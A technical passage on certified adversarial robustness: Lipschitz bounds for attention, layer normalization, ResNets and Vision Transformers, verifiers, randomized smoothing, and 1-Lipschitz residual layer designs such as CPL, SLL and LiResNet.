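The √n in the first bound is unavoidable. Suppose A has a negative eigenvalue −λ with unit eigenvector u. Place one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at −Ru. Each of the n − 1 tokens has score λR² for the lone token and −λR² for the rest, so for large λR² it puts almost all its weight on the lone one. Moving that token by 1 then moves n − 1 outputs by about 1 each, and together they move by about √(n − 1). With W_V equal to the identity, the exact statement is that the Lipschitz constant on the ball is at least

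√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2λR²)).

A similar arrangement works for a positive eigenvalue, with λ replaced by one eighth of that eigenvalue. For 196 tokens and large λR², the constant is at least about 14. Castin and colleagues measured λR² in the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2 and found values on the order of 100 to 1,000. With values that large, the √n growth holds for any practical sequence length.

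The local magnification can also grow like R², as the first bound allows. With one token at zero and the rest split evenly between Ru and −Ru, the variance is close to R², and the magnification grows with it. Attention attains the combined rate R²√n when n grows exponentially with R². In that regime the length-independent bound is also nearly tight, and only the constant inside its exponential could be improved. At realistic lengths, the first bound has the right growth in n for fixed R and in R for fixed n, but its value for a particular layer may be several times too high.

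The R² growth occurs only near special arrangements of tokens. When a typical set of tokens is scaled up, each token eventually puts nearly all its weight on a single token, possibly itself. In the two-token example, the first token had come close to this at 0.1. Castin and colleagues prove that the local magnification then settles at no more than ‖W_V‖√n, whatever the radius. The exceptions, such as a token at zero or an exact tie for the highest score, have probability zero under random sampling. If all tokens are identical and W_V is the identity, attention does not magnify small changes.

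Measurements on real data accordingly fall below the worst case. On text of up to 100 tokens, the largest local magnification in BERT's attention layers grew roughly as the fourth root of n, while adversarial inputs made it grow as √n. Pretrained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded √n on ordinary text because the norms of its token vectors varied with sequence length. These measurements were taken at individual inputs to language models, so they can't certify a Lipschitz bound and don't carry over directly to images.

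The bound for a multi-head attention layer is the sum of the bounds for its heads, so a layer with 12 heads can have a bound 12 times that of a single head. Each head's bound is its own constant times the spectral norm of the matrix that maps its output back into the token.

### Layer normalization

In a transformer, something does limit the length of the tokens. Layer normalization rescales each token separately:

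LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own d coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a small positive constant, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Layer normalization computes the variance separately for each token, so its gain depends on the input, unlike that of batch normalization at test time.

Kim and colleagues write out its Jacobian. If all entries of γ equal a positive number g, the Jacobian treats three kinds of input change differently:

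- Adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on the output.
- A change along x − μ, which makes the token's existing pattern stronger or weaker, has a gain of gε / (σ² + ε)^(3/2).
- Any change at right angles to both of these has a gain of g / √(σ² + ε).

The last gain is the largest, and it rises as the variance falls. With g = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this gain is 1 for a token with standard deviation 1, about 100 at 0.01, and 1,000 at zero. The Lipschitz constant is therefore g/√ε. If the entries of γ differ, replacing g with their largest absolute value gives an upper bound.

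For example, the token (0, 0, 0, 0) stays at zero, while (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001) becomes about (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71). The distance between them grows by a factor of about 707.

Without the constant ε, layer normalization would have no finite Lipschitz constant. It would send (δ, −δ, δ, −δ) to (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−δ, δ, −δ, δ) to (−1, 1, −1, 1) for any positive δ, however small, so two inputs could be arbitrarily close while their outputs stayed 4 apart.

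Normalization also keeps tokens short. The vector (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) has squared length dσ²/(σ² + ε), which is always below d. Every normalized token therefore lies in a ball of radius

R = √d · max|γ| + ‖β‖,

where max|γ| is the largest absolute entry of γ. For d = 768, a common token size, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the radius is about 27.7. Castin and colleagues measured this same length for tokens in a randomly initialized GPT-2, which also has d = 768.

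### A whole Vision Transformer can have a finite constant

Kim and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the standard transformer is unsuitable wherever a network has to be Lipschitz. A Vision Transformer's attention layers, taken alone, have no global Lipschitz constant, but the usual complete network, which normalizes the tokens before each branch, does have one.

In such a network, the attention half of a block computes x + Attn(LN(x)). LayerNorm with ε > 0 has a Lipschitz constant of at most max|γ|/√ε, and its outputs stay in the ball of radius R. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant L_R on that ball, so the branch Attn(LN(x)) has a constant of at most L_R · max|γ|/√ε. The skip connection adds 1, which gives a bound of 1 + L_R · max|γ|/√ε for this half of the block.

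The other half has the form x + MLP(LN(x)), where the MLP processes each token separately. The MLP consists of linear layers with a Lipschitz nonlinearity between them, so it also has a finite Lipschitz constant. Cutting the image into patches and embedding them is an affine map, and so is the final classifier. The whole network is therefore a composition of finitely many maps with finite constants, and the product of those constants is a finite bound that holds for all inputs, even if pixel values are unbounded.

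The resulting number is useless. A Vision Transformer with 12 blocks has 24 branches. Suppose that the learned scales are 1, that ε is 10⁻⁶, and that every attention layer and MLP has a constant of just 1. Each branch then has a bound of 1,000, and the product is

1,001²⁴ ≈ 10⁷².

A margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 7 × 10⁻⁷². The smallest change to an image with 8-bit colour is one step in one colour value, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. The certificate therefore covers no image other than the original.

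Assuming that attention adds nothing also makes the total lower. With ‖A‖ = ‖W_V‖ = 1, 196 tokens and R = 27.7, Castin and colleagues' bound for one head is about 19,000. Including that factor for each of the 12 attention layers raises the total to about 10¹²³.

The bound of 10⁷² is almost certainly far above any magnification that matters for real images. In the same example, two normalized tokens can be at most 2 × 27.7, or about 55, apart. Over 196 tokens, that limits the difference in a branch's output to 55 × 14, or about 780, so all 24 branches together can add at most about 19,000. If the patch embedding also has a constant of 1, two different 8-bit images can't end up more than about five million times as far apart as they began. That is still far too much for a useful certificate, but it is 65 orders of magnitude below the product bound. The product bound uses the maximum gain of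 every normalization, which requires nearly constant tokens at all 24 places and differences small enough to grow without reaching these limits.

Like an ordinary ResNet, a Vision Transformer of this kind therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on it is too large to be useful, and much larger than the ResNet's. Attention's lack of a global constant still matters because no analysis can bound an attention layer by itself. The analysis has to include the normalization before the layer, whose own bound contributes a factor of 1/√ε.

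### What the pixel range changes

A certificate only has to cover valid images, whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues note that any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on such a closed and bounded set. A transformer with fixed weights and smooth layers therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on valid images, regardless of where its normalization layers are or whether it has any.

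This matters for the original transformer design, which normalizes after each addition. Its first attention layer can receive tokens that no earlier layer has normalized, so the argument for a finite global constant fails for that layer. For images, the argument still holds because pixel values are bounded, which bounds the length of each patch embedding.

Without any normalization, the constant is finite but can grow very quickly with depth. An attention output is at most ‖W_V‖ times as long as the longest token, so a block with a skip connection can make tokens up to 1 + ‖W_V‖ times as long. With ‖W_V‖ = 1, the possible length doubles in every block, even if the MLPs add nothing. After 12 blocks, R can reach 4,096 times its original value, which increases the R² in the attention bound by a factor of about 17 million. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that each layer's range depends on the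 weights of earlier layers, and that a finite constant is not useful if it is enormous.

In a network that normalizes before each branch, the pixel range adds very little. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 colour values, so its length can be up to √768, or about 27.7. An embedding that preserves lengths would produce tokens in a ball the same size as the one normalization already guarantees. The pixel range also sets no general lower limit on the variance of a token inside the network, so by itself it doesn't rule out the gain of 1,000 at each normalization layer.

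## What can be certified about an unmodified ResNet or Vision Transformer?

For a standard Vision Transformer, the product bound yields a certificate that covers only the original image. An ordinary ResNet has a much smaller product bound, but it is usually still too large. Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and the network has 16 residual blocks, with every other layer nonexpansive. Dividing the margin by √2 times the product bound gives these radii:

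| Bound per block | Product bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 657 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 0.00011 |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

With a Lipschitz bound of 1.5 per block, the certificate covers a change of fewer than three steps out of 255 in a single colour value. With a bound of 2, it covers less than one step. Certifying the usual radius of 36/255 requires a bound of at most 1.28 per block, and a radius of 1 requires at most 1.13. Relying on a larger margin instead is impractical, because a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 131 at 1.5 per block and about 860 million at 4 per block.

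### Why the product overshoots

The product of two layers' Lipschitz constants equals their combined constant only if the change that the first layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the second layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples horizontal distances and keeps vertical ones, and the next triples vertical distances and keeps horizontal ones. Each has a constant of 3, so the product bound is 9, but together they triple every distance, so the true constant is 3.

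Luo and colleagues describe SeqLip, a method by Virmaux and Scaman that measures this misalignment. Let u be the direction in which a layer's most stretched change comes out, and v the direction that the next layer stretches most, both of length 1. The ReLUs between the layers multiply each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1. If only the largest singular value of each layer mattered, the true constant would be the product bound times the largest possible size of

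Σ tᵢuᵢvᵢ, with every tᵢ between 0 and 1.

For random directions in a high-dimensional space, this factor approaches 1/π. About half of the products uᵢvᵢ are positive, and the worst ReLU pattern keeps only the positive ones. For a chain of 16 such layers, the product bound would be larger than the true constant by a factor of about π¹⁵, or 29 million.

Trained networks gain less than this. Luo and colleagues point out that the directions in successive layers are not independent in practice, and the other singular values also matter. If the second singular value of each layer is half the largest, the SeqLip factor for random directions is about 1.12, which is worse than the product bound. SeqLip suits residual blocks especially poorly because no single direction dominates. For example, a linear block I + J with ‖J‖ = 0.1 has all its singular values between 0.9 and 1.1.

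### A loose bound and a fragile network

The ResNet-56 plotted by Brau and colleagues has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within about 0.07 of the image. A separate problem is that multiplying the bounds of its blocks would certify a much smaller radius than that. If each of its 27 residual blocks had a Lipschitz bound of 1.5, the product would be about 57,000 and the certified radius about 0.00013.

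A perfect analysis could raise that radius by a factor of about 550, to 0.07, because this part of the shortfall comes from the loose bound. No analysis can certify a radius of 36/255, which is about twice as large, because the decision boundary passes within 0.07 of the image, so reaching it would require changing the network.

The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image implies a margin of 0.34. That is one-thirtieth of the ResNet's margin, yet the guaranteed radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails. Tighter analysis can only help with images on which the network is already robust. As Brau and colleagues point out, a better estimate can't make up for training that never pushed the boundary away from the images. This comparison covers one image, so it can't show how often each problem is the limiting one.

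### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and co-authors, bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network at once. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further. If the input changes by Δv and the output by Δz, then

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

Let Δx be the change in the network's input and Δf the change in its output. LipSDP searches for the smallest L and a nonnegative weight λᵢ for each ReLU such that

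‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ L²‖Δx‖²

for every Δx and every Δz. The sum is never negative for changes that real ReLUs can produce, so the inequality implies ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. Since both sides are quadratic, the condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the best weights is then a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

The method can prove what the bound 1 + K could not about the block x − 0.5 ReLU(x). Here Δv = Δx and Δf = Δx − 0.5Δz. With λ = 1/2, the left-hand side is

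(Δx − 0.5Δz)² + Δz(Δx − Δz) = Δx² − 0.75Δz²,

which never exceeds Δx². The block is therefore nonexpansive. For 16 such blocks, the bound drops from 657 to 1, and the radius for a margin of 10 rises from 0.011 to 7.1. For the block x + 0.5 ReLU(x), no choice of weights gives less than 1.5, because that is the true constant.

Network size is the obstacle to applying LipSDP to a standard ResNet. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) builds a training method on the LipSDP condition and reports that the computation in its semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of activations. The first layer alone of a standard ImageNet ResNet has about 800,000 ReLUs (64 × 112 × 112). A matrix with one row and one column for each ReLU would have about 640 billion entries and take up about five terabytes.

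Splitting the program into one small problem per layer removes the obstacle, but ul Abdeen and colleagues show that the solution for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm, so multiplying the solutions gives the product bound again. A tighter bound requires treating several layers together.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no method can be both exact and fast on every network unless P = NP. Luo and colleagues add that, under a stronger conjecture about computational hardness, no fast method can even approximate the constant well in general.

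### Bounds around one image

A global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, including ones that look nothing like an image, but a certificate for one image only requires a bound that holds near that image. In a small enough neighbourhood, many ReLUs are always on or always off, so the network is much closer to linear.

Fast-Lip, which Luo and colleagues describe, uses this. It first computes a range for the input of every ReLU over a ball around the image, then sorts the ReLUs into always on, always off and uncertain. ReLUs that are always on pass changes through, those that are always off block them, and only the uncertain ones make the gradient uncertain.

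Suppose a network has one input and three ReLUs, which contribute 1, 3 and −0.5 to the gradient when they are on. If each ReLU could be on or off, the gradient lies between −0.5 and 4, so the Lipschitz bound is 4. If the first is always on and the second always off near a particular input value, the gradient there lies between 0.5 and 1, so the local bound is 1.

A local bound holds only inside the ball for which it was computed, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and M/(√2 L), where M is the margin and L is the local bound. A larger ball leaves more ReLUs uncertain and raises L, so the method has to balance these two limits and repeat the computation for each image. For the ResNet-56 image, any ball that reaches the decision boundary has a local constant of at least about 100, so a local bound can't give that prediction a useful certified radius either.

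LipMIP computes the exact local constant of a ReLU network by mixed-integer programming, which searches over the ReLUs' on-off patterns. It works in two norms other than the Euclidean one, and Luo and colleagues count it among the methods that need the most computation. CLEVER needs far less. It samples gradients near an image and extrapolates to their likely maximum. Its estimates are often close, but they can't support a certificate because they are not proven upper bounds.

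### Bound propagation

Bound propagation can certify a prediction without a Lipschitz constant. For one image and one set of allowed changes, it computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole set. If that bound is positive, none of those changes can alter the prediction.

The method encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line passes through zero and can have any slope from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the class scores back to the pixels, produces a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over a Euclidean ball around the image is its value at the image minus the radius times the length of its coefficient vector.

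Each pair of lines introduces some error, and the errors accumulate because the method treats ReLUs separately even when they depend on each other. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks that exploit this. One of their designs contains differences such as

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s),

which can't be negative, because both terms share the same s. For s between −1 and 1, the best available lines give a lower bound of −0.45. A hundred such differences added together would have a lower bound of −45, although their sum is never negative.

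The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, reduces this error in two ways (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent and splits uncertain ReLUs into two cases, on and off. A ReLU is exactly linear within each case, so the error disappears. But every split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce more than a billion.

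A verifier is complete if it always either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. Katz and co-authors proved that the problem a complete verifier must solve is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. This limit concerns the worst case, and many individual images are easy to settle. Incomplete verifiers avoid the difficulty by sometimes answering "unknown".

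Each run of a verifier also checks only one radius. Binary search can turn these checks into a certified radius, but narrowing a range from 0 to 1 down to 0.001 takes ten runs per image.

### The networks that verifiers attempt

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what size of network these tools are tested on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists three image benchmarks with residual or attention networks. A benchmark instance is usually one image with one set of allowed changes.

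| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |

These figures describe the problems set, and a tool may run out of time before it settles an instance. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and takes inputs with 150,528 values. ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the transformers in the competition. The competition's transformers also use batch normalization, which avoids the input-dependent gain of layer normalization.

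The number of input values that vary also limits verification, along with the number of parameters. Another benchmark from 2026 includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer parts, but only five input values vary. A verifier can divide a five-dimensional set into small pieces, but this is infeasible when thousands of pixels vary.

The radii in the competition aren't directly comparable with 36/255. Its robustness problems typically use a box, in which every input value can change independently by up to a fixed amount. The largest Euclidean ball around the image that fits inside this box has a radius equal to that amount. A proof for changes of 1/255 per value therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 1/255, although it also covers some much larger changes, up to the corners of the box, which are about 55/255 away from a CIFAR image.

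A verifier's proof is also only as reliable as its code. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on their networks with known answers and found one implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances.

### Certifying attention

Attention adds another difficulty, which comes from multiplying queries by keys to compute the scores rather than from the softmax. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studies how far the output of a single attention head can move in a given direction when each input token can move within a small set. If the query is fixed, the scores are linear in the remaining tokens, and an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case. But if the query can move too, the problem is NP-hard when each token can move within a box, even with two tokens.

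Ataei's certificate introduces a new variable for each product of two unknowns and requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues. This is another semidefinite program, with extra constraints for the exponentials in the softmax. The error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, while the range of the output shrinks in proportion to the radius, so the certificate becomes relatively more accurate as the radius shrinks.

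On all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small, the certificate was tighter than CROWN's, a standard form of bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The median error was about 1% of the output's range when each token could move by 0.1% of its length, and it was 21% when each token could move by 2%.

These results fall far short of certifying a full Vision Transformer. They cover one head at a time, and the perturbations apply after layer normalization, so the results exclude that layer's gain. The computation is also slow, with a median time of 22 seconds for a head attending to 5 tokens and 382 seconds for 13, which is roughly cubic growth. If that growth continued, one head would take about two weeks per output token for the 196 tokens of a standard image.

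Ataei also shows why bound propagation gives loose bounds for layer normalization. A perturbation of length ρ to a token with d coordinates can contribute at most ρ²/d to the variance that layer normalization computes. A method that bounds each coordinate separately has to allow for a change of nearly ρ in every coordinate at once, so its bound is (d − 1)ρ²/d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, this is 767 times too large. Choosing better bounding lines doesn't help, because the error comes from treating the coordinates separately.

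### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids all of this by treating the network as a black box. It takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value.

Let p(x) be the probability that a particular class wins when noise is added to the image x, and let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Ψ(2) is about 0.977, the probability that a standard normal variable is below 2. Brau and colleagues give the central result, which is that the transformed score

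Ψ⁻¹(p(x))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network is.

Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base network assigns the class to some region of the input space, and p is the share of the cloud inside that region. Among all regions with the same share, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ can lose the most from the move. Its share falls from Ψ(a) to Ψ(a − ‖δ‖/σ), where a = Ψ⁻¹(p). So for any region, Ψ⁻¹(p) falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

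For example, a base classifier on the number line that switches class abruptly at zero has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its score jumps there. After smoothing, the probability of the positive class is Ψ(x/σ), and the transformed score is x/σ, which has a slope of exactly 1/σ. Smoothing therefore doesn't require the base classifier to have a finite Lipschitz constant, so it can be applied to a model with dot-product attention.

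If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

When the runner-up receives all the remaining probability, the radius simplifies to σΨ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 then requires p_A, the top class's probability, to be at least 97.7%.

To achieve this, the base network has to recognize very noisy images. For a 224 × 224 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, far more than the certified radius of 1. An ordinary classifier does badly on such images, so researchers usually train it on noisy ones, which changes the weights but not the architecture.

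Smoothing also takes many runs, because a finite number of votes can only estimate p_A. The method computes a lower limit for p_A that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. At that confidence, if all n votes agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/n), so certifying a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5 takes at least 301 unanimous votes. If the class's true probability is 98%, just above the required 97.7%, certifying the same radius takes roughly 25,000 votes. Even 100,000 unanimous votes can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ, which is less than 1 when σ = 0.25.

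The guarantee can also fail because of sampling error. At 99.9% confidence, a test of 10,000 images could produce up to about ten false certificates. More votes or a stricter confidence level can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

On ImageNet, smoothing has nevertheless certified standard architectures at a radius that the product bound cannot approach. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached about 54% without training any new network. It used a pretrained diffusion model to remove most of the noise and passed the result to a pretrained Vision Transformer, so each vote required running both networks.

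## Which residual blocks never increase distances?

The block x − 0.5 ReLU(x) never increases distances, because its branch opposes changes in the input without overshooting. Meunier and colleagues build the same property into a block of any size, the convex potential layer (CPL):

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Training sets the matrix W and the vector b. The function σ acts on each coordinate separately and can be ReLU or any other nondecreasing function with slope at most 1. The branch applies W, then σ, then the transpose of W, and scales the result by 2/‖W‖². Because this scale depends on W, the block is nonexpansive for any nonzero W that training produces.

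### Why the convex potential layer is nonexpansive

The branch is the gradient of a convex function, one whose graph never curves downwards. Let φ be a function of one variable with derivative σ. For ReLU, φ(t) is t²/2 when t is positive and zero otherwise. Since σ never decreases, φ is convex, and so is the sum

F(x) = Σ φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. The gradient of F is Wᵀσ(Wx + b), so the block moves x a step downhill on F. Two points moving downhill on a convex function don't drift apart if the steps are small, but a step that is too long can carry them past each other and leave them further apart than before. The proof therefore has to limit the step size h.

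Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv = WΔx be the resulting change in the input of σ, and Δz the change in its output. Because σ has a slope between 0 and 1, every coordinate satisfies ΔvᵢΔzᵢ ≥ Δzᵢ², the inequality on which LipSDP relies. Adding up the coordinates gives

ΔxᵀWᵀΔz ≥ ‖Δz‖².

The block's output changes by Δx − hWᵀΔz, and the squared length of this change is

‖Δx‖² − 2hΔxᵀWᵀΔz + h²‖WᵀΔz‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖Δz‖².

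The right-hand side is at most ‖Δx‖² whenever h is between 0 and 2/‖W‖², because the inner product with Δx then offsets the squared length of the branch's response.

CPL uses the longest step that the proof allows, and the scalar case shows why. With W = 1 and b = 0, the block is

x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

The block x − 2ReLU(x), which has a step size of 2, sends 3 and 5 to −3 and −5, which are still 2 apart. A step size of 1 gives x − ReLU(x), which sends every positive number to zero. A step size of 2.5 gives positive inputs a slope of −1.5, so the block stretches the distances between them.

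In higher dimensions, the scale fits only the direction that W stretches most. If W is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.5, ‖W‖² is 9 and the scale is 2/9. The first coordinate becomes −|x₁|, but the block barely changes a positive second coordinate, multiplying it by 1 − (2/9) × 0.25, or about 0.94. With 3/√2 in place of 0.5, the block would map every positive x₂ to zero. A CPL network can therefore have a true Lipschitz constant well below its bound of 1.

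Meunier and colleagues suspect that this slack both lowers their certified accuracy and explains why their networks did so well under attack. At an attack radius of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, their smallest network's accuracy was over 10 percentage points higher than that of a network of orthogonal layers. But the attack ran for only ten steps, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate value of ‖W‖. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ until it settles on the direction stretched most. Meunier and colleagues run one round per training step and 100 rounds before certifying. The estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, so stopping early makes the step too long. If the estimate is 1% too low, the block can stretch distances by about 4%.

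Orthogonal layers come out of the same analysis. A matrix A with Aᵀ = −A responds to every change at a right angle, so the ordinary residual step x + Ax can only lengthen it. The midpoint rule avoids the problem by evaluating A halfway between the old position and the new one, which gives

(I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)x.

This matrix, the Cayley transform, is orthogonal. Solving the continuous flow dx/dt = Ax exactly gives a matrix exponential, which is also orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) approximate this exponential with a short series.

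### A separate scale for each neuron

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), by Araujo and co-authors, replaces the single number ‖W‖² with one scale per neuron. In a form equivalent to the one that Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, give, the layer is

x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with entries

tᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢᵀwⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ.

The positive numbers qᵢ are further trainable parameters. The proof for CPL carries over if

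‖Wᵀu‖² ≤ Σ tᵢuᵢ² for every vector u.

This follows from expanding the left-hand side into terms (wᵢᵀwⱼ)uᵢuⱼ and applying 2|uᵢuⱼ| ≤ (qⱼ/qᵢ)uᵢ² + (qᵢ/qⱼ)uⱼ² to each pair. With u = T⁻¹Δz, the bound keeps the squared length of the branch's response small enough that the response's inner product with Δx offsets it.

For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5, the scales are 9 and 0.25, and SLL turns both coordinates into −|x|. The long first row no longer weakens the effect of the short second row. SLL also computes its scales directly from the weights, without an iterative estimate.

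But tᵢ uses absolute values, so it doesn't account for cancellation between rows. Suppose W has three rows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If the qᵢ are equal, every tᵢ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, while ‖W‖² is 1.5. CPL therefore takes the longer step here, so neither layer is better for all weights.

### A linear branch

Hu and colleagues introduced LiResNet, a linear residual network, in 2023. Its blocks can stretch distances, but their Lipschitz constants are easy to find. The branch is a single convolution W without a nonlinearity, so the block is one linear map, (I + W)x. Adding I to W only adds 1 to the central kernel weight that connects each channel to itself, so I + W is still a convolution, and power iteration can estimate ‖I + W‖ directly. If W is −0.5 I, this norm is 0.5, while the bound 1 + ‖W‖ is 1.5.

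LiResNet applies its nonlinearity, MaxMin, after the block. MaxMin splits the coordinates into pairs and sorts each pair. Training uses GloRo, by Leino and co-authors, which keeps the product of the norms down by including the network's Lipschitz bound in the loss. The certificate uses the resulting bound, which may exceed 1.

An obvious objection is that (I + W)x is just another convolution, so the skip connection adds nothing that a plain network couldn't learn. Hu and colleagues reply that it makes deep networks easier to train. They tested this by training three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same width and loss:

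| Blocks | CRA at 36/255, plain convolutions | CRA, conventional residual blocks | CRA, linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Plain convolutions and linear residual blocks can represent the same linear maps, but only the networks with linear residual blocks improve with depth, which supports the reply. Conventional blocks train at every depth but stay 5 to 6.5 points behind, probably because the bound 1 + K penalizes every active branch, even those that shrink distances.

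### The EMMA loss

Hu and colleagues also changed the loss. GloRo's original loss penalizes only the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one. With many classes, that class keeps changing during training. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one epoch to the next for over 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

Their replacement, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), pushes against all rivals at once. Let f_y be the score of the correct class, fᵢ the score of a rival, and Kᵢ a Lipschitz bound for the difference between them. The network can currently certify a radius of

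κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ)/Kᵢ

against that rival. EMMA limits κᵢ to the range from zero to the target radius ε, calls the result εᵢ, and computes

−log [exp(f_y) / (exp(f_y) + Σ exp(fᵢ + εᵢKᵢ))].

This is ordinary cross-entropy, except that every rival's score is higher by the amount that it could gain on the correct class within εᵢ.

Suppose the correct class scores 4, two rivals score 3 and 1, both Kᵢ are 4, and ε is 0.5. The certified radii are 0.25 and 0.75, so EMMA raises the first rival by 0.25 × 4, to 4, and the second by 0.5 × 4, to 3. The first rival now ties with the correct class, so training pushes its score down harder than the second's. If a rival is already ahead of the correct class, its εᵢ is zero, and training works on its plain score first. Training also treats εᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the first rival's raised score would equal f_y by definition, and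 the loss would have zero gradient with respect to that rival's own score.

Training LiResNet with the EMMA loss instead of an earlier GloRo loss raised CRA by 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet but by only 0.1 on CIFAR-10. LiResNet's lead on CIFAR-10 therefore comes almost entirely from its architecture.

### Comparing the designs on CIFAR-10

The published results at 36/255, all without generated training images, are close:

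| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, largest | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| SLL, largest | 236 million | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| LiResNet, small | 5 million | 78.7% | 64.4% |
| LiResNet, large | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% |

The small LiResNet matches the largest CPL network with about one-fiftieth of the parameters. SLL's result may come mostly from its size, because the result fell to 59.5% when Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into the large LiResNet architecture. But they had designed that architecture for their own blocks, so the test may understate what SLL can do. SLL is far stronger than CPL at larger radii. At 108/255, its largest network has a CRA of 51.3%, against 33.0% for CPL. Hu and colleagues tested LiResNet only at 36/255.

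Prach and colleagues made a more even comparison of CPL, SLL and five other 1-Lipschitz layers. They used the same convolutional architecture for all seven, tuned each separately, and trained every network for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. At the best of four model sizes, CPL reached 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and SLL 62.8%, which reverses their order in the published results. SOC was highest at 66.3%. The three layers with a skip connection, CPL, SLL and SOC, generally did better than the others. They also looked for vanishing gradients in layers that can shrink distances and found no signs of them. Their study does not include LiResNet.

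The layers differ more in computation and memory than in accuracy. Training with CPL takes only slightly longer than with standard convolutions, even though each CPL layer runs two convolutions. Training with SOC takes about three times as long. SLL is comparable to a standard convolution in small networks, but the computation for its scales grows with the cube of the number of channels. During training, CPL and SLL store about three times as many intermediate values per layer as a standard convolution. In two orthogonal designs, Cayley and LOT, the memory for the weights grows with the number of pixels, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB.

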